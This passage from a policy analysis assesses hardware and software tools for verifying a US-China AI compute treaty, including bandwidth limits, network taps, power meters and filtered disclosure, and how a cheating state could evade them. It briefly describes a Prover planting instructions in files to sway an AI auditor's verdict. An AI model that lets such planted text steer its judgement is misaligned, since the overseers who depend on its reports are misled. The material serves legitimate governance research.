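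Some crude measures are surprisingly strong. Scher and Thiergart describe a bandwidth limit that divides a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group can exchange data quickly, but the links between groups can carry little more than a chatbot's answers, which is far less than large training runs need. At half its top speed, as in the earlier example, a single group of 128 H100s would take about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the lower speeds common in real training, it would take about six. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the limit with minor changes to existing technology and without reading any code, though inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a faster cable. How long such limits would work depends on whether developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

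A deal that relied on measures like these could also change the AI forecasts themselves, since the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, but there is a 20% chance that an interim deal delays it until 2031. The chance that retrofits are ready in that case rises from 10% to

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20

That raises the overall chance from 55.5% to 58.5%. If the chance of an interim deal were 50%, the overall chance would rise to 63%. The gain is modest because transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2028 in most of the example's futures, but the new hardware is least likely to be ready without help if AI arrives that early.

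### Money in a crisis

A serious AI accident could release far more money than anyone is offering now, and perhaps persuade chip makers to cooperate. Waiting would then reduce the chance of being ready by less than the table suggests. If emergency spending let a late retrofit programme make up half of the difference between starting late and starting now, its chance of being ready would be about 47% instead of 39%, and the advantage of starting now would shrink from 16.5 points to about 8.

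Money could pay for rival designs in parallel, extra test equipment and reserved factory time, but it would be less effective at producing experienced people. If the field has about 15 full-time engineers, as Milton estimates, a tenfold expansion would leave nine newcomers for every experienced engineer. The Joint Verification Experiment was quick only because scientists had already developed its methods.

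A crisis could also make the two governments less willing to work together. Anestrand expects short AI timelines to force governments to hurry, but thinks they might also increase international tension or bring disasters. Reduced cooperation would hurt joint tests most, since they need both governments' consent.

Mowshowitz thinks a good plan can't depend on transformative AI arriving after 2027, but must have a fallback in case it does. For verification, that means having inspectors, chip records and firmware checks ready within months while also starting on the hardware that takes years. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early on FlexHEG, on data centres that both sides can trust, and on tracking existing chips and the factories that make new ones. Chip records are part of both the short-term and the long-term work, because inspectors could use them immediately and the later mechanisms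 also need them.

Governments could also start manufacturing and installing the hardware, which takes years, before they agree on a treaty that would use it. CNAS notes that security features built into chips don't have to be used immediately. However, chip owners might reasonably want to know what the features are for before a treaty exists.

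## Whether tools built now will fit later AI

If governments install monitoring hardware before they agree on a treaty, that hardware may have to enforce rules nobody has written yet on models nobody has designed yet. A device that suits the data centres of 2026 could be of little use by the time most data centres have one. For a tool to fit later AI, three things must still be true when governments come to use it:

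- It measures something that matters, meaning something closely tied to what AI can do.
- It works on the hardware that developers are using.
- It withstands the attackers of the day.

A device could still count operations accurately long after the count has stopped being a useful sign of danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

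### The same ability for less compute

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP works only while dangerous abilities need more compute than that, and better algorithms and data reduce the need every year. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take, after t years,

C₀ ÷ rᵗ

The best-known estimate, for 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, which means it halved roughly every eight months. If it keeps halving exactly every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the limit.

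Most newer estimates show a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. It used three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability increases with compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better software. Its central estimate was a sixfold fall each year, with a plausible range from no fall to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

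| Yearly fall in compute needed | Need halves every | 10²⁶ FLOP today becomes, in three years | Drops below 10²⁵ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 2.8 times (close to the older estimate) | 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10²³ | 1 year |
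| 50 times (top of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

If the computing needed for the same work falls tenfold a year, a run that now takes 10,000 H100s just under four months would take 100 of them 12 days in 2029. Those 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so a run this small would be outside the layers' scope.

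Some people expect even faster change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the minimum compute needed to train a model to a given ability fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the data are averaged.

There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI found published estimates whose ranges together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The savings may also be smaller for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In an experiment Epoch AI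 describes, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

If that pattern holds, a cheat with a small cluster would gain less than the table shows, and a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would keep its own limit effective for longer. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about real models assume that the trend continues over another 100,000-fold increase in compute. Better data may explain much of the progress instead. In distillation, for example, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A cheat could distill any strong model that the treaty allowed people to run.

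Tools for warning about a rival's lead should stay useful for longer than tools for enforcing a fixed ceiling on what AI can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued without a treaty, the largest runs would be 125 times bigger in three years, but a Verifier who could spot them would still learn which country was ahead.

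The rate could also rise if AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs together. Setting a compute limit requires a closely related number, so measuring efficiency in frontier models would be a cheap and useful addition to a verification programme.

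### Progress after the main training run

Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successful attempts, and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. These methods took off at roughly that time. Studies listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. They also found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

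A treaty can count reinforcement learning as training, but it must define which computation counts. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on initial training, 5 × 10²⁴ on generating practice answers and 10²⁴ on updating the model with the best of them. If the practice answers count, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the run is over the limit. If they don't, the total is 7 × 10²⁴ and the developer doesn't have to declare the run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model at the limit, that would take 10,000 H100s less than three hours.

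A limit on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American rule, since revoked, had one of 10²⁶, both based only on training compute.

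Inference is much harder to limit than training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Running it for long enough to reach dangerous abilities might still take a large cluster, which inspectors would probably be monitoring already. But that protection will weaken as AI becomes more efficient. Tadepalli combines four estimates of the rate of improvement, giving priority to one for inference, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, in three years 100 hidden chips could do as much as nearly 1,600 can now.

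This shift affects some tools more than others. A power meter that can tell training from inference is less informative when a model gains its abilities during inference. Fingerprints of model weights also become less informative, because a developer might generate practice answers for long periods without changing the weights. Rerunning samples of declared inference becomes more relevant. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

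### More sites and different chips

The chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly, which is why developers put them in one place. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Sending that much data once an hour requires a connection of about 2.2 gigabits a second. Sending it once a day requires only 93 megabits a second, which many homes have, although the copies may learn less efficiently if they combine so rarely.

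*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several large data centres from decentralised training, which could pool many small clusters or even consumer graphics cards. Only decentralised training poses a serious problem for a Verifier, because large data centres can be found and their computation added up. It is unclear how far low-communication training methods can keep up with the frontier. The companies most able to improve these methods are still working on them and publishing the results, as Google did with Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

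Low-communication training could get around the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart propose. A single group of 128 chips would need about two and a half years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but eighty groups working together could finish in 12 days, or 24 if this method wasted half their computation.

Splitting up a run also gives the Verifier more chances to catch a cheating state. If a state hides 10,000 chips in 100 containers, and each container has an independent 2% chance of discovery, the Verifier has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. A state that hid all the containers in the same way would face a lower risk, because the chances would not be independent, but it would still need power, staff and a data connection at every site.

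Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, since each site has to hold a copy of the model. A one-terabyte model fills 13 H100s before any training starts. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, and intelligence agencies could search for the sites. Governments could also require monitoring of smaller clusters, though this would require many more inspections.

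Chips will change too. Any verification tool built into a chip needs the cooperation of its maker, which for a US-China deal might mean both Nvidia and Huawei. A tap on a cable depends less on who made the chip, although the software that reruns declared work has to reproduce how each new type of chip rounds numbers. Some companies now sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects these to be inefficient for initial training, if they work at all, but warns that a determined state might use them anyway. Factories are likely to change more slowly, since new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Counting chips at the factory should therefore remain useful for longer than most checks on how people use them.

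Consumer graphics cards are a bigger worry in the long run. Harack and colleagues note that the best ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover them or make manufacturers limit their AI performance. Barnett thinks compute-based limits would probably become unworkable if one card could train a dangerous model. Suppose a card performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP now, a year's running on one card would be enough to reach it in about four and a half years at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, or in ten years at the older rate. Both estimates ignore the card's small memory and assume that small runs benefit as much as large ones, so they are probably too short.

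### Attackers with better AI

AI agents can already break into real systems, as OpenAI's did in July when they attacked outside companies. Daley writes that AI can provide better ways to evade a treaty as well as help monitor one.

Verification depends on a lot of software, including the firmware in chips, the programs that rerun declared work and the databases that record who owns which chip. If AI can easily find flaws that used to take experts months, governments should have less confidence in a security feature that human attackers failed to break in 2024. They would need to keep retesting it with the best AI available for as long as they used the equipment.

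Some protections depend much less on software. Better AI cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so location checks will keep part of their value, although they still depend on the chips' keys staying secret. An optical splitter has no code to attack. Cryptographic commitments should last unless someone finds a weakness in the hash function. The Prover could commit to everything with two unrelated hash functions, so that a flaw in one would not spoil years of records.

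Barnett points out that suspicion alone can ruin a monitoring system. If Washington thinks Beijing has probably found a way round the devices, it will not rely on them, even if it is wrong. The two governments could then show each other everything their chips run, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Either option would require them to give up much more than a working monitor would, and switching off the chips would also end the economic benefits of the models already in use.

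### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues anticipated many of these problems. Their report deliberately assumes that:

1. Developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres too.
2. Algorithms may improve quickly, which would make a given amount of compute far more powerful.
3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
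4. A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They intend their schemes to work even if all four come true. Both main schemes rely on cryptographic commitments and a neutral data centre. One gets the commitments from security features already in some AI chips, and the other from new devices on the network. States could run both at once, so that a flaw in one would not undermine the other.

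The schemes cope well with better algorithms because the equipment records what happened, while the rule is set separately. Governments could lower the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP and keep the same devices. This stops working once someone could break the rule using only hardware outside the system, such as consumer graphics cards.

Distributed training is harder to deal with. The same devices could work in a small data centre, but governments would need many more of them, along with people to inspect and guard them. A device can also monitor only the chips it is attached to, so it can't reveal undeclared sites. To find those, Harack and colleagues would rely on intelligence and other checks that a state can make without another state's permission. Satellites are of little help when the sites are small. A weak search would limit the whole regime, however good the devices are.

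Secret military work is the hardest case. Two rivals would have to trust a neutral data centre with some of their most sensitive data, and Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for building one still needs research. They also suggest studying data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places after inspection. If neither option satisfied the armed forces, a treaty would probably have to exempt military sites, and a state that wanted to cheat would have an obvious place to do it.

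None of the four assumptions is about attackers with much better AI, although the report calls for research into whether the chips' security features can resist extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. The conclusion that states could verify rules on computing within a few years is therefore strongest for declared civilian data centres. It is much weaker for hidden or secret sites and for equipment that must withstand attackers using the AI of the 2030s.

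### Designs that can change

Nobody can predict which kinds of computing will matter most in 2031, so it makes sense to record widely now and choose the rule later. Suppose a treaty starts in 2028 and ignores practice answers, but by 2030 they turn out to matter. If network taps have been committing to all the data since the start, the Verifier can apply a new definition to the old records and count the runs that would have broken it. That would help the governments choose a sensible new limit, even if they agreed not to punish anyone for work that was legal at the time.

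The Verifier needs little storage for this. A cable carrying 100 gigabits a second moves about 1,080 terabytes a day. With one 32-byte hash for each megabyte, the Verifier stores about 35 gigabytes of hashes for each day's data. The developer must keep all of the original data, because it does not know which parts the Verifier will ask for. Most cables carry less than their maximum, but the two governments would still have to agree on how long developers must keep everything.

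Keeping records longer also increases the harm a rival could do with access to them. Daley warns that a state has to consider what its rival could infer from stored data with future AI as well as today's. A record of when each data centre was busy may look harmless now but later reveal a military project. Hashes reveal less than logs or power readings, so governments could keep the hashes for years and delete the rest after a few months.

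Equipment should also be able to accept new rules. A secure update could change the limit on a FlexHEG device, change what counts as training or repair a software flaw, but it couldn't add a missing sensor or fix a flaw in the silicon. Engineers could reduce some of these hardware problems by giving taps more capacity than today's cables need and putting the parts most likely to age in modules that inspectors can swap. Spare capacity would cost much less than replacing every device.

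The limits need regular review. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows its limits to change after it comes into force. In a two-country deal, however, a government that was benefiting from an outdated limit could refuse to lower it. To prevent this, the limit could fall automatically every year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged.

Reviews cannot keep lowering a compute limit forever. A limit that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell tenfold a year would be 10²² after three years. A single server with eight H100s could exceed that in about two weeks, so governments would have to monitor universities and small businesses. Falling compute needs also reduce the benefit of getting better at finding hidden chips. A Verifier who learned to find clusters of 100 chips as reliably as it now finds clusters of 1,000 would gain 3.3 years if the compute needed for an ability halved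 every year, but only one year at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate.

Adaptable tools therefore give governments more time, and slowing the research that makes the tools obsolete would give them still more. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training for this reason, and Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Barnett also classifies these problems by how easily governments could undo them. Governments could reverse a failure of monitoring and, with difficulty, the spread of distributed training, but undoing an improvement in algorithms would be almost impossible.

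The table below applies these points to the main tools. "Fails" means that governments would have to replace the tool or manage without it. "Revise" means that new settings, new software or wider coverage would keep it useful. "Holds" means that it would need little change. The ratings are rough judgements, and the first column assumes that 100 chips have become enough for a violation. Signed reports fail against better attackers if the flaw is in the silicon. Taps do well because they record data without interpreting it, so an attacker has less to exploit. The bandwidth limit is one of the quickest tools to build but would probably be among the first to become obsolete.

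| Tool | Abilities need less compute | More inference and reinforcement learning | Training across many small sites | New kinds of chip | Attackers with better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite searches | Fails | Revise | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Records of who owns which chips | Revise | Holds | Holds | Revise | Revise |
| Location checks | Revise | Holds | Holds | Revise | Revise |
| Signed reports from chips | Revise | Revise | Holds | Revise | Fails |
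| FlexHEG devices | Revise | Revise | Revise | Revise | Revise |
| Network taps | Holds | Holds | Revise | Revise | Holds |
| Reruns of declared work | Holds | Holds | Revise | Revise | Revise |
| Power meters | Revise | Revise | Revise | Revise | Revise |
| Slow links between 128-chip groups | Fails | Fails | Fails | Revise | Holds |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Revise | Holds | Holds | Holds | Revise |

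## Ways that building early could do harm

Some verification tools could do damage before any treaty exists, and bad tools could lead to a bad treaty. These risks weaken the case for building early, even though a government that pays for the tools hasn't promised to use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that hardware-based monitoring is unproven at scale and warns that it could threaten users' interests if governments introduce it haphazardly.

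### Monitoring that gets too good

Daley argues that better detection can make a deal harder, because software that detects a banned training run can also expose information that the deal was never meant to reveal. Even if reports confirmed only that each run obeyed the limit, a series of them could show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. Records of when chips were out of service could show how reliable a country's computing would be in an emergency. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and shipments of parts to estimate when the next model is due.

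Daley describes a feedback loop:

1. A government that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over.
2. With less data, the other government is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Nobody has observed the whole loop in AI, since no such regime exists, and it isn't inevitable. In the earlier example, k was the harm done by access for a given level of detection. Suppose new software doubles what the Verifier can detect from the same data but triples the harm from what else it learns. Then k rises from 4 to 6, and only a detection rate of exactly 0.5 works, where before any rate from 0.5 to 0.75 did. If the harm grows only by half, k falls to 3 and any rate from 0.5 up works. The outcome depends on whether detection or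 harm grows faster, and engineers have some control over that.

Daley's remedy is filterability, which means designing devices to reveal compliance and little else, like the INF missile sensor. A technical body would state what each device can reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Limiting leaks across a whole regime would be harder, because a hostile state could combine the results of many tasks with whatever its spies had found.

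Rowstron built a working channel of this type in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026). An AI auditor runs in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip described earlier, and reads the Prover's private files. It can answer the Verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When he gave the auditor the wrong code for some papers, it could tell the difference.

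Eighty bits is far too little to copy a model, but it can be enough to reveal a secret. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility in a million, and a single question could reveal whether a data centre does military work. Because the cap applies to each session separately, a Verifier with one session a day could extract a 256-bit encryption key within a week if the auditor had access to the key and answered every question. The two governments would therefore need to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

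A Prover could plant instructions in the files to influence the auditor's verdict, and Rowstron's system records this but cannot prevent it. The prototype also relies on an outside company's AI model, so that company sees some of the private data.

Harack is more hopeful, and points to a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic that protected the secrets of both sides. This kind of test could let an outsider check a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions. But all three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, and rival states might not want such a test to succeed.

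Filtering also has a drawback for the Verifier, because a government that receives only a yes or a no has to trust whatever produced the answer. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a joint technical body instead passes everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing, so each can reach its own conclusions. Leaks could also speed up the race that the treaty is meant to slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that developers might learn of their competitors' breakthroughs and use them.

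### Chips that answer to another government

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sells in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The United States had lifted its block on H20 sales only about two weeks earlier.

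A US proposal about future chips cast suspicion on chips already on sale. China Daily (2025) reports that the regulator cited as grounds US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by unnamed US experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links the lawmakers' demands to a bipartisan bill of May 2025, presumably the Chip Security Act.

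Beijing may not have been entirely sincere, since it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The accusation was awkward for Nvidia either way, because it is hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function. Verification researchers who publicise what chips could report, or how a government could disable them, may make later cooperation harder even before they build anything.

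Some proposed devices give good reason to worry. The guarantee processor that Ammann and Dalrymple describe could enforce different rules in different places. They call enforcement optional, but it matters to a Chinese buyer who decides whether to use it. A government that could switch off a rival's AI chips might be tempted to do so in a trade dispute, and those chips might serve hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories.

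Governments could also misuse monitoring at home, by watching what researchers and companies compute or by deciding who may train large models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* accepts that centralised power could increase the risk of misuse, but says it is unclear how much such mechanisms would add to existing digital surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt individuals and most businesses. That exemption may not last, because as the compute threshold falls, monitoring would eventually extend to universities and small companies. Legislators could at least require a new vote each time the coverage expands.

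Governments can also impose controls without verification. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users as well as military ones. If the United States could reliably check how buyers use chips, it could replace some of those bans with narrower rules.

Several safeguards could make abuse harder. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests open-source sensor designs, so that anyone can check that the sensors send out only what is intended. Inspectors would still have to check samples from the factory. The nuclear precedent suggests that joint manufacture works only for very simple circuits. *If you can't trust then verify* recommends designing for distrust "from the bottom up", which Cankaya's scheme aims to do by using separate computers for each side.

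Requiring approval from several parties could protect against coercion or make it easier, depending on what they have to approve. Baker and colleagues would require it for any enforcement action, so that neither government could shut down the other's chips alone. But a government caught cheating could then veto its own punishment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a large training run cannot start until every party has signed. Either government could then halt the other's work by refusing to sign, as it could with jointly signed chip licences.

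Separating the equipment for checking from the equipment for enforcement would be simpler. A network tap that only records hashes cannot turn anything off. Governments would have to respond to violations themselves, without the automatic limits that a FlexHEG device could impose, but Beijing would have much less reason to fear the equipment. Researchers have paid less attention to such objections than to engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess technical feasibility but set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

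### Research as a substitute for a decision

Some governments may fund verification research to avoid negotiating. A study costs little, looks responsible and postpones an argument with industry. A reluctant minister could quote the field's own publications as grounds for waiting. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get round today's devices, and Shih and colleagues write that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and consultation. Both judgements are reasonable, but a government could use them to justify delaying indefinitely.

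It is hard to show that research has ever delayed a treaty. Cochran suspected that the Reagan administration used verification as a distraction, but he was an opponent interpreting its motives. The seismologists in Geneva worked for twenty years, but for much of that time the superpowers would probably not have signed a ban anyway. The world has spent so little on AI verification that this work can hardly be what keeps governments from negotiating. The risk will grow if a large programme gives them an excuse to delay.

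Daley expects some demands for better tools to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Governments could make these harder to use by setting the standard before they know the results. They would have to say how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably and how fast, and how to count a run split over several sites. For example, they might require that:

- the system detects a 10²⁵ FLOP run on 1,000 chips in a declared data centre, with 80% probability, within 30 days
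- it produces no more than one false accusation a year
- testing ends by June 2028

The two governments would also have to decide what happens after the test. If the system passed, they would begin talks on using it. If it failed, they would begin talks on a deal that relied on more intrusive inspections. Without that second commitment, a failed test would just give them another reason to wait.

A later president could ignore the standard, and new training methods could make it obsolete. But raising the standard after a successful test would at least require a public explanation. For the same reason, Daley wants new demands for access to rest on tested evidence.

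### Tools that work only in demonstrations

Suppose two governments sign a deal believing that their equipment would catch 90% of violations, when the true figure is 30%. Using the payoffs in the worked example and leaving out the harm from access, the expected payoff would be 7.6 for cheating and 6 for complying. A government that discovered the weakness would therefore have a reason to cheat. The other would keep complying, perhaps for years, and could end up worse off than if it had never signed. The failure might also discredit the next attempt at a deal.

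Recent work on power meters shows how easily this could happen. Gargiulo and Kulp's laboratory results might encourage a government to rely on meters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied the harder problem of how much hidden computing a meter can rule out when the operator is trying to deceive it. On Nvidia's A100 chips, an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. With the strictest additional checks, including reruns of the declared work, the Verifier could reduce the possible hidden work to about 6%. Mauricio Baker, the paper's second author, also led the RAND paper that proposed such meters.

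Other tools have similar gaps. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that signed reports from chips are probably not enough on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. MIRI adds that even perfect security would not be enough for deals that require safety tests, because the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage. The equipment could prove that a model had passed a test that doesn't measure the danger.

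Equipment can also make an innocent government look guilty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns against escalating over ambiguous technical signs, citing the overconfident judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It says every investigation of an alarm should end by identifying either a technical fault or deliberate cheating.

The best protection is to have skilled attackers test the tools and to publish the failures. But a detailed report could help a cheat, and opponents of a treaty could treat every flaw as fatal, as they did after research on muffling nuclear tests. Daley suggests that testers agree in advance on which attackers to consider, disclose their funding, let others repeat the work and report how uncertain the results are. For the most sensitive attacks, a panel with security clearance would keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions. This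 would help only if both governments trusted the panel.

### Whose standard

The first system that works could become the standard because it is already installed. Ammann and Dalrymple want a successful prototype to lead to agreed industry standards, which would make the hardware cheaper and easier to check. But if American companies design the chips and certify their keys, a Chinese government that joined later would have to trust keys it had no part in creating or ask everyone to replace working equipment. After the H20 dispute, it might well see an invitation to adopt the American system as a trap. The American government would be just as suspicious of a system designed in China.

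Governments could reduce this risk by standardising what the devices produce and letting each country build its own. Cankaya's scheme comes close to this, because each side supplies its own computers and the two agree in advance on the format of the findings. The scheme would also let zero-knowledge proofs replace the reruns if such proofs become practical, so the first version need not be permanent.

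Developing several designs also gives researchers from both countries a chance to work together on at least one. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues is a small start. But the field is too small to support many designs. By Milton's estimate, five competing projects would have three full-time engineers each, and perhaps none would finish. Two or three designs with different weaknesses seem more realistic. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years might reasonably choose just one and accept the risk of lock-in.

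### Which harms are reasons not to build

Most of these harms come from installing equipment widely rather than from developing it. A test on a few servers with a public model exposes almost nothing and gives nobody control over a rival's chips. In the earlier break-even calculation, a 1% chance of £120 billion in damage would cancel the programme's benefits. A flaw in millions of chips with a remote off switch could do that much damage, but it is hard to see how a small test could.

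Governments should not build a shutdown mechanism that only one of them controls, or hide reporting features in exported chips. Either would justify the suspicions China voiced about the H20 chip, and publishing the designs afterwards would not restore trust.

The hardest objection to answer is that a verification system could concentrate power. The safeguards mostly protect the US and Chinese governments from each other, and do little for anyone else if the two agree. The two governments could use a shared system to decide who else may train advanced AI, and other countries would have few ways to object. Limits on the system's scope and a role for third countries would help, but anyone who fears joint US-Chinese control more than unrestrained AI has a reason to oppose the whole programme.

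Daley's loop, false confidence and lock-in are reasons to build carefully. Stopping the research would not remove the first two risks. Intelligence agencies will get better at analysing data anyway, and a frightened government might rely on whatever untested devices it could find. The risk of delay depends less on the tools than on whether governments commit in advance to acting on the results.
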